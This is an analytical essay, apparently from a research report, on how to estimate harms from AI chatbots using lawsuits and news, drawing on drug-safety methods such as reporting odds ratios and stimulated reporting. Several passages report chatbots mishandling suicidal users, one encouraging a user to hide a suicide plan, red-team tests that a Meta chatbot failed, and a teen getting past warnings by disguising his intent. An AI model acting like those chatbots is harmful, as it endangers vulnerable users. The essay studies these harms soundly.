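It is tempting to take the known AI cases and multiply them by a factor from another field. The available factors vary enormously:

| Harm | Share that entered the record | Harms per recorded harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent hospital injuries, New York (malpractice claims) | 1.5% | 65 |
| Consumer fraud (complaints to an agency or bureau) | 4.8% | 21 |
| Debt-relief fraud | about 20% | 5 |
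| Weight-loss fraud | under 1% | over 100 |
| Drug reactions, median of 37 studies | 6% | 17 |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, Canada | 4% | 25 |
| Severe skin reactions, one Australian centre | 71.6% | 1.4 |

Chung and colleagues found 36 separate cases in the news. Depending on which row's multiplier we use, the true number would be anywhere from 50 to more than 3,600. Limiting the choice to a single field doesn't narrow the range much, because the multipliers differ by a factor of at least 20 between the two kinds of fraud and about 18 between the two sets of skin reactions. The New York figure is also based on only eight patients, and using the upper end of its margin of error, 3.2%, would halve the multiplier.

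Multiplying the number of recorded cases to estimate total harm also assumes that every recorded case is genuine. Dividing New York's 3,570 claims by the 1.53% claim rate would give about 233,000 negligent injuries, more than eight times the researchers' estimate, because many of the claims did not involve negligence. A sound estimate needs both the share of public cases that are genuine and the share of genuine harms that become public, and we have neither figure for AI.

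Under-reporting is probably least common for the best-known kind of AI case, a death with surviving chat logs. Mengesha and colleagues consider conversations about self-harm unlikely to enter a database unless they lead to physical harm. Relatives look for an explanation after a death, and the logs show which product was used and what it produced. The damages are large, the defendant is rich, and law firms are bringing such cases. Canada's unreported skin reactions are a reason not to assume that every death comes to light, but the doctors there had no prospect of compensation to prompt them to report. Some deaths must still go unnoticed, especially among adults who lived alone and left nobody who could unlock their phone. But multiplying the known deaths by 17 or 65 would probably give a figure that is far too high.

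The view is much more plausible for harms short of death. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots mishandle talk of suicide or self-harm in millions of conversations a year, while the databases contain a handful of individual cases. Many of those conversations may have done no lasting damage, though.

Harms that nobody has counted are harder to argue about. If chatbots were slowly eroding millions of people's skills, there would be very few public cases, but there would also be very few if they weren't, so the lack of cases doesn't show which is true. Localio and colleagues had reviewers who found 272 negligent injuries in the hospital files, so they could say that most such injuries never led to a claim.

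## The view that public cases are signals to be tested

Drug regulators also work without a full count of the harm. They can't examine everyone who takes a new medicine, so they search spontaneous reports for patterns worth investigating. They don't use the number of reports to estimate how common a harm is. If public cases of AI harm are like these reports, the chatbot lawsuits can show that something may be wrong but not how often it goes wrong.

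*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) takes this approach to 185 accounts of mental health harm that people linked to chatbots. The people had chosen to come forward, and there were no surveillance data to compare their accounts with. The researchers therefore looked for "preliminary safety signals" and did not try to estimate how common the harms were or determine whether chatbots had caused them.

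In drug safety, a signal is information that suggests a new link between a medicine and an effect strongly enough to be worth checking. A risk is the probability and severity of harm in a population. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (2024), Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two. In many papers, researchers use side-effect reports to estimate how common an effect is or to rank drugs by safety, a habit critics call "pharmacovigilance syndrome".

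### How spontaneous reporting works

In the United States, spontaneous reports on medicines go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Each one names the suspected drug and the effect and usually gives the reporter's occupation, such as physician or lawyer. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) counted about 20.7 million reports in the FDA's database from 2004 to mid-2026, after removing 4.1 million duplicates.

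Reporters don't have to prove their claims, and neither do people who submit reports to VAERS, the US vaccine database. James Laidler tested this by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The database accepted the report, though someone eventually contacted him to ask for permission to delete it, according to *How vaccine litigation distorts the VAERS database* (2006) by Orac, the pen name of the surgeon David Gorski.

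These systems are best at finding rare, serious effects that seldom have any cause other than a drug. A trial with 3,000 patients will probably include no case of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. A million patients would have about 100 cases, and even if doctors reported only 6% of them, the regulator would receive six reports. Six reports of a very unusual heart rhythm in people taking the same new drug are hard to ignore.

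Suicide and psychosis are much more common, and both occurred long before chatbots existed, so six reports of suicide among ChatGPT users are a weaker signal than six reports of the heart rhythm. The chat logs partly make up for this. If a chatbot encouraged a user to hide a suicide plan from their family, the log is evidence of a dangerous failure, whether or not it caused the death.

After finding a signal, analysts investigate it by checking whether the effect is already known, then reading the individual reports to see whether the cases resemble one another and whether the timing makes sense. Cutroneo and colleagues note that the FDA publishes the coded data but not the written accounts, which contain private details. Researchers on AI harms have the opposite problem, because court complaints quote long passages of private conversation but there is no large, coded set of reports to compare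 them with.

Even in medicine, many signals are never tested. According to Cutroneo and colleagues, most published analyses of this kind go unnoticed by regulators and are not confirmed by later research.

### The reporting odds ratio

Popular drugs attract more reports of every kind, so analysts don't simply count reports of an effect. They ask whether the effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug. To do this, they sort all the reports in the database into four groups:

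| | Reports of this effect | Reports of other effects |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds of the effect in the two rows:

*reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = ad ÷ bc*

A ratio of 1 means that the effect is equally common in reports on this drug and in reports on other drugs. Analysts usually call a result a signal if there are at least three reports and the whole 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, lies above 1.

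The formula contains no figure for how many people took the drug or how many of them came to harm. Everything in it is a count of reports, so anything that changes who reports can change the ratio. In the following invented example, the drugs do exactly the same amount of harm in every row:

| | a | b | c | d | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1 |
| Lawyers triple the reports of this effect from this drug | 30 | 990 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 3 |
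| Publicity triples all reports on this drug | 30 | 2,970 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1 |
| A lawsuit over another drug adds 2,000 reports of this effect | 10 | 990 | 3,000 | 99,000 | 0.33 |

Twenty extra reports triple the ratio. The confidence interval then runs from about 2.1 to 4.3, so the drug has a signal by the usual standard. This is stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity, warnings or litigation rather than by more harm.

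Publicity that brings in complaints of every kind has no effect on the ratio, because *a* and *b* grow together. Something close to this happened in the Netherlands in March 2007, when about two million people watched a television programme that questioned the safety of statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients sent in 251 reports about statins from March to June, compared with 30 in the previous four months. But *Media attention and the influence on the reporting odds ratio* (van Hunsel, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2009) found that the ratios for different side effects stayed similar (the correlation between the earlier and later ratios was 0.83). The main exceptions were muscle and joint pain, which the programme had mentioned. Muscle pain rose from 34% of patients' statin reports to 44%.

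Lawsuits can distort the ratio more than a programme like this can. A law firm looks for people who took a particular product and suffered a particular injury, so nearly all the reports it generates count towards *a*.

### How lawyers' reports inflated a signal 25-fold

Tenofovir disoproxil is an HIV drug that has been the subject of mass litigation in the United States over bone and kidney damage. Qi and colleagues studied reports linking it and other drugs to osteonecrosis, the death of bone that has lost its blood supply, at sites other than the jaw. They compared American reports with those in Canada and Japan:

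| Reports included | Tenofovir cases | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, all reporters | 7,027 | 157.9 | 153.4 to 162.6 |
| United States, health professionals only | 148 | 6.33 | 5.38 to 7.45 |
| Canada | 3 | 6.24 | 2.00 to 19.4 |
| Japan | 18 | 10.5 | 6.60 to 16.8 |
| Japan, HIV patients only | 11 | 2.75 | 1.26 to 6.00 |

Lawyers sent 5,937 of the 7,027 American cases, or 84.5%. Excluding them and the other non-professional reporters reduced the ratio to a twenty-fifth of its original size. The narrow confidence interval around 157.9 accounted only for chance, and thousands of reports from law firms can narrow an interval without making the estimate any less biased.

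Deleting the reports marked as coming from lawyers isn't enough to correct for litigation. Of the 1,090 tenofovir cases that remained, 942 didn't come from health professionals either. Litigation probably prompted some of those too, since reports that law firms solicit can reach the FDA through consumers or manufacturers with the reporter's occupation left blank. Across all the drugs in the study, 46 of 47 signals remained when Qi and colleagues removed the reports marked as lawyers', but 35 remained when they kept only reports from health professionals.

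Reports from Canada and Japan provide another check because lawyers file few of them. None of Canada's 496 osteonecrosis cases, across all drugs, came from someone recorded as a lawyer, and lawyers sent only about 0.02% of all Japanese reports. Three Canadian cases are too few to be conclusive on their own, but the Canadian and Japanese ratios are both far below 157.9 and fairly close to the figure for American professionals.

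A signal remained after these corrections. Part of it may come from HIV itself, which raises the risk of osteonecrosis. Comparing only HIV patients lowered the Japanese ratio to 2.75, but the confidence interval was still above 1. The same comparison in the American data gave 27.5, because the patients in the lawsuits also had HIV, so their reports stayed in the sample. Qi and colleagues left tenofovir off their final list of signals because its ratio fell by more than half in reports from professionals, but they don't rule out a modest link.

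Someone who ignored every tenofovir report because lawyers had sent most of them would have missed that possible link. Similarly, the role of law firms in the chatbot cases is a good reason to distrust the number of cases, but not to assume that chatbots are harmless.

### How one scandal can hide other harms

Stimulated reporting can also hide signals for drugs that nobody is suing over, which is called masking. In the last row of the invented example, a lawsuit over another drug adds 2,000 reports of the same effect, which triples *c* and lowers the ratio for our drug from 1 to 0.33. A true signal with a ratio of 2 would fall to 0.67 and be missed.

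Qi and colleagues measured it with 34 drugs with no plausible way of causing osteonecrosis, such as antihistamines. Their ratios should have been about 1, but all 34 were below 1, and the median was 0.16. Removing the reports on two heavily reported groups, the HIV drugs involved in litigation and a group of bone-strengthening drugs known for damaging the jaw, raised the median to 0.38. Then removing steroids, a well-established cause of osteonecrosis, raised it only a little further, to 0.44.

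Removing the first two groups also more than doubled the ratios of the remaining drugs. The ratio for prednisone, a steroid, rose from 8.11 to 19.4. Another 43 drug names became signals. Most are probably false alarms, since they are given to patients whose illness or steroid treatment could explain the bone damage. But the original analysis would have missed a real problem among them. A low ratio in a database full of reports from litigation is therefore weak evidence that a drug is safe.

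### When lawsuits drive reports of real and unproven harms

Stimulated reporting can inflate the signal for a real side effect. The chemotherapy drug docetaxel causes hair loss, sometimes permanent, and American patients have sued over the permanent loss. Yajima and Uesawa (2026), in *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia*, found a ratio of 58.31 for docetaxel and hair loss across all reports, but only 3.68 in reports from health professionals. Lawyers had sent 14,720 reports and consumers 14,148. Reports from non-professionals jumped after the end of 2016, around the time the mass litigation began, while reports from health professionals stayed fairly steady.

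The lower figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Oncologists expect chemotherapy to cause hair loss, so they may see no reason to report it, while a patient whose hair never grows back has a strong reason to. Restricting the data to reports from professionals removes much of the influence of lawsuits but gives more weight to what professionals think is worth reporting. A similar filter on chatbot reports might keep the psychiatric admissions and exclude most cases of loneliness or dependence.

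Lawsuits prompted reports of a harm from vaccines that later research did not support. Goodman and Nordin (2006), in *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source*, searched the American vaccine database for reports connected with litigation, using words such as "lawyer" and "attorney" and excluding phrases such as "legal guardian". Orac gives the figures from the full paper. Apart from reports on the Lyme disease vaccine, there were seven litigation-related reports in 2000 and 213 in 2002. Lawsuits accounted for none of the autism reports in 1999 but 35% in 2002. Among reports that mentioned thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, the share rose from zero in 2000 to 87% in 2002.

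A chart of autism reports by year would have shown a rise, much of it due to litigation. Goodman and Nordin thought they had missed some litigation-related reports, so the true effect of litigation was probably larger. They asked researchers to account for changes in the source of reports before drawing conclusions from a trend. The same advice applies to AI, where a chart of lawsuits by filing date would show a surge in September 2026 because of one shooting in February.

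### Television and the thyroid tablets

News coverage can have a similar effect without lawsuits. In 2007 New Zealand began switching patients to a new version of Eltroxin, a brand of the thyroid hormone thyroxine. The active ingredient was the same, but the tablets looked different and contained different inactive ingredients. The national monitoring centre received more than 1,400 reports about the new version in 18 months, compared with 14 about the old one in the previous 30 years.

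Faasse, Gamble and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, compared reports in the month before and the month after each of three television stories in 2008:

| | Median reports per day before | Median reports per day after |
|---|---|---|
| First story | 0 | 13.5 |
| Second story | 6 | 18.5 |
| Third story | 12 | 15.5 |

The third increase was small enough to be chance. After the first story, reports of the symptoms mentioned on television rose more than reports as a whole, and after the second, only those reports rose significantly. Three regions whose local newspapers covered the story heavily had 22% of the country's population but produced 41% of the reports, while Auckland, which had less coverage, had 31% of the population and produced 16%.

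In tests, the old and new tablets delivered the same amount of hormone on average. Many patients probably had ordinary symptoms, such as tiredness, and blamed the tablets after watching the news. Others may have developed real symptoms because they expected to, which is known as the nocebo effect.

Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, interpret the same episode very differently. They argue that patients normally report few side effects, so the coverage may have prompted people to report problems that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. On this reading, the low number of reports before 2007 was the misleading part of the record.

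Events in Israel partly support Dew and colleagues. When the composition of Eltroxin changed there in 2011, health professionals began to hear about problems, mostly signs of too much or too little thyroid hormone. They didn't know that the tablets had changed, so they could hardly have been looking for problems with a new version. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* adds that the health ministry could have acted earlier if the company had told it what had already happened in Denmark and New Zealand. The average result of a laboratory test also doesn't rule out problems in a minority of patients, who may absorb the two versions differently.

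The surge in New Zealand could therefore reflect a small real effect as well as a large amount of stimulated reporting. An investigator couldn't separate the two by counting reports, and would have to measure hormone levels before and after the switch in the patients who complained.

A surge in chatbot cases raises the same problem. After months of stories about AI psychosis, more families will look through a relative's chats and find disturbing conversations. Some will have found the real cause of a breakdown that had puzzled them, and others will blame the chatbot for an illness that was already developing. Reports from both groups would add to the count in the same month.

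### Where the tools fail for AI

Each of these methods has a possible equivalent for AI, but the data to support it are mostly missing.

The reporting odds ratio requires many reports of ordinary problems for comparison. In the FDA's database, *b* and *d* include millions of reports of rashes, headaches and upset stomachs. Databases built from news stories contain few such reports to compare deaths with.

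Heavy news coverage of deaths linked to ChatGPT could mask a warning sign about another product. Chung and colleagues reviewed 71 news articles. Of the 61 with a recorded outcome, 35 involved a suicide and 26 something else. Suppose we treated these 61 as a database of reports and added ten reports on a new companion app, four of them suicides. The ratio for the app would be (4 × 26) ÷ (6 × 35), or about 0.5. Four suicides in ten reports would alarm a regulator, but the app would appear to have half the usual association with suicide because so many of the other reports involve suicides.

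Researchers can't restrict the data to reports from health professionals either, because incident databases, unlike the FDA's, have no field for the reporter's occupation. They could search the articles for words such as "lawsuit", as Goodman and Nordin did, and exclude the matches. That might help them spot trends, but it would leave few cases to study, because most of the articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed mention a lawsuit.

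Clinicians could fill part of this gap, but they have little reason to try. While a psychiatrist who suspects that a drug harmed a patient knows where to send a report, one who admits a patient with delusions about a chatbot might only write a case study or mention it to colleagues. The chatbot may not appear in the notes unless somebody asks about it.

Comparing countries would be difficult for a different reason. Qi and colleagues could use Canada and Japan because those countries had their own reporting systems and few reports from lawyers. No country has such a system for chatbots. Families abroad can also sue in California, as the Habibs did, so American litigation can affect foreign cases.

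A chatbot also changes more than a drug does. A tenofovir tablet from 2010 contains the same molecule as one from 2020, but "ChatGPT" has been the name of many different models. When the parents of the woman who had tapered off her epilepsy medication sued, OpenAI replied that the model involved was an earlier version and that newer ones are better at recognising emergencies, according to *31岁工程师听信ChatGPT减药建议后死亡，AI风险再受拷问* (吕, 2026), a Chinese news report. If OpenAI is right, a signal based on her death would partly describe a product that people no longer use. New Zealand's regulator could send the disputed tablets to a laboratory, but outsiders can't test an old model once the company has withdrawn it.

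Drug-safety analysts also check what happens when a patient stops a drug (dechallenge) and restarts it (rechallenge). If the patient's hair grows back after stopping and falls out again after restarting, the drug is more likely to be the cause. Reports often lack these details. Gupta, Teasell and colleagues (2026), in *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists*, studied 697 reports of hair loss with the weight-loss drug semaglutide. Only 97 had an entry for rechallenge, and in 17 of those the hair loss had returned.

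Investigators could ask the same questions about delusions, and the dates in a chat log would show when someone stopped and restarted. But people often stop using a chatbot because they have gone into hospital, where they also get medication and rest, so their recovery may have little to do with stopping. Deliberately restarting the conversations to see whether the delusion came back would be unethical, and neither test works when the user has died.

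### Proposals for reporting side effects of chatbots

Several groups have proposed reporting systems that would supply some of the missing data. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests extending Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and professionals report suspected side effects of medicines, to mental health harms from AI. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which runs the scheme, has already published a study of how people identify and report harm from digital mental health tools and whether they know about Yellow Card (Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad, *Digital Mental Health Technology*, 2025). *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register open to professionals, users and families. In the United States, the American Medical Association has asked Congress to require safety monitoring and reporting of adverse events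 (*AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*, 2026).

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed reporting system for AI in general. They would begin by requiring reports of a narrow set of severe events and leave milder harms to voluntary reporting. They worry that broad or vague rules would discourage participation or flood the system with poor reports. Their design would probably capture deaths and hospital admissions fairly well. But analysts would need the milder reports as a background for comparison, and a voluntary system might collect them very unevenly.

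A reporting system also needs categories that don't assume what caused the harm. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes recording harmful outcomes that occur around the time someone uses a chatbot or other digital system, without implying that the system caused them. Reports would describe the type of problem, its suspected mechanism and its severity, along with features of the user and the product. This would avoid labeling cases "AI-induced psychosis" before the cause is known.

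Whatever categories it used, a public register would from its first day attract reports prompted by the existing lawsuits and news coverage. Law firms could encourage clients to file reports, as they appear to have done with tenofovir. The register's designers can't prevent this, but they can make such reports easier to identify by asking who is reporting, whether a lawyer is involved, when the harm occurred and which model the person was using.

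Some proposals would depend less on people coming forward. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) urges companies to share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers, including worrying conversations that led to no reported harm. Those conversations would help researchers see how people who were harmed differed from people who weren't. Companies would still decide what counted as worrying, unless an outside body set the definition.

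Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, go further and leave out reports. They argue that psychological harm can't be monitored directly, because it may develop over many conversations and depends heavily on the individual user. They used 47,062 artificial responses to build detectors for eight kinds of risky chatbot behaviour. A company could run such detectors on all of its chatbot's replies, or on a random sample, and calculate how often each behaviour occurs. Publicity and lawsuits would not affect that rate in the way they affect reports, and the rate would have a proper denominator, the number of replies checked. The rate would not show how many users came to harm, since one person may ignore a reply that another acts on.

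## The view that lawsuits yield the best evidence

Detectors like the ones Akpinar and colleagues built help outsiders only if companies publish the results, and few laws require them to. Lawsuits can force companies to disclose evidence through discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Plaintiffs can demand internal emails and test results, question employees under oath, and ask the judge to penalise a company that holds something back. Journalists can ask for the same documents, but nobody has to provide them. Some lawyers and doctors therefore see lawsuits as the best source of evidence on dangerous products, and the argument extends to AI.

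Wagner's *When All Else Fails* (2006) is about products in general. She argues that when manufacturers conceal what people need to know to judge a product's safety, suing them is sometimes the only way to encourage safer products. Roy Shapira, another legal scholar, argues in *Law as Source* (2018) that court cases extract information about powerful organisations that reporters could not have obtained themselves, and that reporters then turn it into stories. If Shapira is right, a lawsuit and its news coverage are often a single source. A newspaper that repeats a complaint's account of a chatbot conversation, for example, hasn't confirmed it.

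### Tobacco and drug company files

Tobacco is the usual example. Cigarette companies publicly disputed for decades that smoking causes cancer. In the 1990s American states sued them over the cost of treating smokers, and the companies had to produce tens of millions of pages. Settlements in 1998 required them to make many of those papers public, and the University of California, San Francisco, now keeps an online archive of more than 14 million industry documents. Historians have used such papers to show that company scientists privately accepted much of what their employers denied.

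But by the early 1960s, epidemiologists had compared smokers with non-smokers and established that smoking kills, without needing the tobacco companies' files. The files showed what the companies knew and when they knew it, which mattered a great deal to juries but hardly affected estimates of the risk.

Drug companies' files are more likely to contain evidence on the risk itself, because the companies run the trials. *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks* (Kesselheim and Avorn, 2007) reviews eight drugs that ended up in court. For the best known, the painkiller Vioxx, a journal article on one of the main trials left out some of the heart attacks among patients taking the drug, and a subpoena made the omission public five years later. Bayer had reports by 1999 suggesting that its cholesterol drug cerivastatin carried ten times the risk of severe muscle breakdown of other statins,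 but it had not processed all of them. The maker of the diabetes drug troglitazone described abnormal liver tests as threefold rises when some were more than twentyfold. Kesselheim and Avorn conclude that lawyers and their clients often end up as "drug safety researchers of last resort".

Kesselheim and Avorn chose drugs for which the courts had already played a part, so their review can't show how often discovery turns up anything important. The courts could also be late, as with Vioxx, which had already been withdrawn by the time of the subpoena. The two also concede that lawsuits built on poor science drove Bendectin, a nausea drug that was probably safe, off the market.

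### What the courts have revealed about AI companies

A complaint and a document from discovery are very different kinds of evidence, although news stories often treat them alike. Plaintiffs write the complaint at the start of a lawsuit, usually before they have seen the company's files, and nobody has yet tested its claims. Discovery comes later and can take years. At trial, witnesses face questions from both sides.

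The complaints against OpenAI rely mainly on material the plaintiffs already had, especially users' copies of their chats. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued in October 2026 also drew on whistleblowers and on OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This material is useful, but it is not what people have in mind when they compare lawsuits to the opening of the tobacco archives.

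The lawsuits over social media have got further, and some of the defendants also make chatbots. In the first Los Angeles trial, a 20-year-old woman known as KGM blamed Instagram and YouTube for her depression. Her lawyers showed jurors a Meta document that said the way to "win big with teens" was to "bring them in as tweens". According to a second memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although users had to be at least 13. In March 2026 the jury awarded her $6 million against Meta and Google, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The judge used a power reporters don't have when she compelled Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to testify, and in July she ordered him back for the second trial (Law360's *Meta's Zuckerberg Ordered Back For 2nd LA Social Media Trial*).

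A separate case brought by New Mexico produced documents about chatbots. Damon McCoy of New York University, an expert witness for the state, had access to the files Meta turned over in discovery. They included a June 2025 report on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Meta's product failed 66.8% of the tests on child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of those on suicide and self-harm, according to Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*.

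Few outsiders would have seen these figures without the lawsuit, but the figures are easy to misread. They give the share of tests that the product failed, and testers try to provoke failures, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations could be far lower. Axios published its first version before Meta had replied. Its later headline, *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found*, changes the meaning considerably, because companies test products before release partly to find such failures. McCoy's own university kept the original wording in *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, published by NYU Tandon.

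New Mexico also obtained emails and messages about Meta's AI companions. The state alleges that Zuckerberg overrode safety staff who wanted to keep the bots from having sexual conversations with minors. One employee wrote in March 2024 that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls and that the refusal was Zuckerberg's decision. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking and points to a message from the same batch, in which an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted explicit conversations blocked for younger teenagers. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, so both sides rely on other people's reports of his views.

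The headline of Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) attributed the claim to a court filing. A Pakistani outlet ran the story as *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, which presented one party's allegation as a court's finding.

Journalists had uncovered part of this story without legal discovery. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 on sexualised conversations with Meta's bots, and Reuters published the company's permissive guidelines that August. The lawsuit also revealed who inside Meta had objected, and when.

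### How plaintiffs' lawyers select

A company can fairly object that plaintiffs' lawyers, not the company, choose which of its users go to court. The size of the likely payment is only one of the things those lawyers consider.

Lawyers first have to find clients. Injury firms advertise, and support groups put potential plaintiffs in touch with one another. Allan Brooks, one of the people suing OpenAI, has helped run the Human Line Project, a group for people who say that chatbots harmed them or a relative. Someone who joins such a group has usually decided that the chatbot was to blame, and will soon meet others who have sued. A person who had an equally bad breakdown but blames it on a divorce won't think the advertisements are meant for them.

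A few organisations bring many of the cases. By Bernard and Hendrix's count, Tech Justice Law and its partner firms had filed about a dozen suits against OpenAI in California's state courts before adding four more in October. The total of about 16 would be roughly half of the 33 suits in the coordinated proceeding by December. If these lawyers prefer a certain type of client, that type will be overrepresented in the cases as a whole.

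Lawyers have good reason to prefer cases that offer the defence no obvious alternative explanation for the harm. In its October press release, Tech Justice Law describes Mathias Habib as "a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental health issues" who was at the top of his class, and says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. These claims may all be true, but they also describe the kind of case a lawyer would look for. A man with twenty years of schizophrenia might have had the same conversations and come to the same end, but he would be a much less attractive client. If lawyers often turn such people away, the public cases will overstate how dangerous chatbots are to healthy users relative to ill ones.

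Lawyers must also choose what to quote. Some users leave thousands of messages, and a complaint can reproduce only a few. Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the suicide of her daughter Alice, who had used ChatGPT since 2023. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) quotes one of the chatbot's lines from the lawsuit: "Maybe this is just the end." Those six words are chilling for a suicidal person to read, but they come from about two years of use. The complaint also records that ChatGPT had suggested a crisis hotline more than once. Lawyers have some reason to include such facts, since the company has its own copy of the logs and will use whatever they leave out.

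Finally, lawyers publicise the cases. Tech Justice Law's release linked to the complaints and quoted the boy's father and three lawyers, which gave a reporter on a deadline most of a story. One of the lawyers used his quotation to call for an end to the "AI arms race". The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, is equally open about its aims. Its *Litigation Case Study* of an earlier suit against OpenAI describes litigation as a powerful tool for regulating technology. Campaigners' cases can be accurate, but campaigners have little reason to publicise a typical case if a more shocking one is available.

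### How companies select

Companies can't choose who sues them, but they have a lot of control over what the public learns from a lawsuit. The simplest way to keep evidence from coming out at trial is to settle first. Character.AI and Google settled with Megan Garcia in January 2026, so no jury heard her case. Snap and TikTok settled with KGM before her trial began, so the jury decided only the claims against Meta and Google.

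In August 2026, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, in a case due to last through October. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that less than ten days into the trial, Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion, its largest settlement, while denying the allegations. The head of one campaign group credited the "devastating evidence that was emerging in the trial". If he is right, Meta settled because the evidence was strong, and the settlement kept the public from hearing the rest of it. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects the audit reports to stay confidential.

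Evidence can stay secret even after lawyers obtain it in discovery. Kesselheim and Avorn describe a 2005 settlement that resolved more than 8,000 lawsuits over olanzapine, an antipsychotic linked to weight gain and diabetes, for $690 million. The settlement barred disclosure of the discovery documents, which included data on how often the side effects occurred. The plaintiffs' lawyers had seen these rates, but the doctors who most needed that information could not. Some of the company's documents reached the public only through other litigation over the same drug.

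Judges often agree to such secrecy. *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (Reuters, 2019) examined the 115 largest groups of defective-product suits in the federal courts over 20 years. Judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health or safety in about half of them, and in 85% of those they gave no explanation. One of its main examples came from a state court, where West Virginia had sued Purdue Pharma in 2001 over its marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. The evidence stayed sealed for years while the opioid epidemic grew.

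Courts are right to seal some records. A chat log may contain a dead teenager's private thoughts, or the names of friends who never agreed to be in a lawsuit. Unsealing every record might also deter families from suing.

Arbitration clauses keep other disputes out of court. Many technology companies, including OpenAI, have put these clauses in their terms of service. A private arbitrator then hears the case, usually with less discovery and no public record. Relatives suing over a death may have a better chance of avoiding the clause than a living user does, because they never accepted the terms. If so, arbitration skews the public record toward deaths by keeping out claims by users who survived.

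Companies also publish statistics based on their own definitions. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning depend on what OpenAI counts as a sign, and outsiders can't check the conversations. Arturo Béjar, a former child-safety leader at Meta who testified in Oakland, made the same complaint about social media, telling Bansal and Hendrix that the level of harm "cannot be what Meta says it is".

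### Two accounts of the same chats

The first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI shows both kinds of selection. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents and the company both had his chat history, and each side used the parts that helped its case.

Arshad (2025), *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, gives the parents' main figures, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* covers their argument about the product's design. OpenAI gave its side in a November 2025 court filing, which Claims Journal (2025) reported, and in a statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). The Decoder covers both sides.

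| | Adam's parents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main count from the logs | ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times | ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times |
| Safeguards | The system flagged 377 messages, yet the conversations continued | He repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings |
| Life outside the chats | ChatGPT isolated him from the people he loved | He told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it |
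| Cause of death | "The predictable result of deliberate design choices" | A full reading shows that ChatGPT did not cause it |
| Complaint about the other side | OpenAI rushed out a model despite safety concerns | The parents quoted "selective portions" of the chats |

The two main counts could both be correct, though they sound contradictory. A reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline mentions suicide, so some of OpenAI's 100 helpful replies are probably among the parents' 1,275 mentions. The parents' figure combines good replies with terrible ones. OpenAI's figure leaves out what the chatbot wrote the rest of the time, and the next message could have undermined a referral.

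Neither side gave the most useful number, the share of Adam's suicidal messages that received a safe reply. If he sent 400 such messages, to use a hypothetical figure, a hundred referrals would cover at most a quarter of them. The published counts also don't show when the referrals came. If nearly all came in the first month, the safeguards weakened as the conversations went on, but if they were spread evenly, the safeguards were unreliable from the start. An engineer would need to know which of these happened.

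OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that the court would decide what became public. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company asked people to reserve judgement on such cases because initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances. The request is reasonable, but it also applies to the company's own filing.

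### Which disputes reach a trial

We might hope that trials would sort this out, since a jury hears both sides. But very few disputes get that far, and the ones that do are unusual. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning. A trial costs money, so both do better by settling unless their estimates are far apart. If each side cares only about the award in this one case, they go to trial when

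*plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > total cost of a trial ÷ size of the award*

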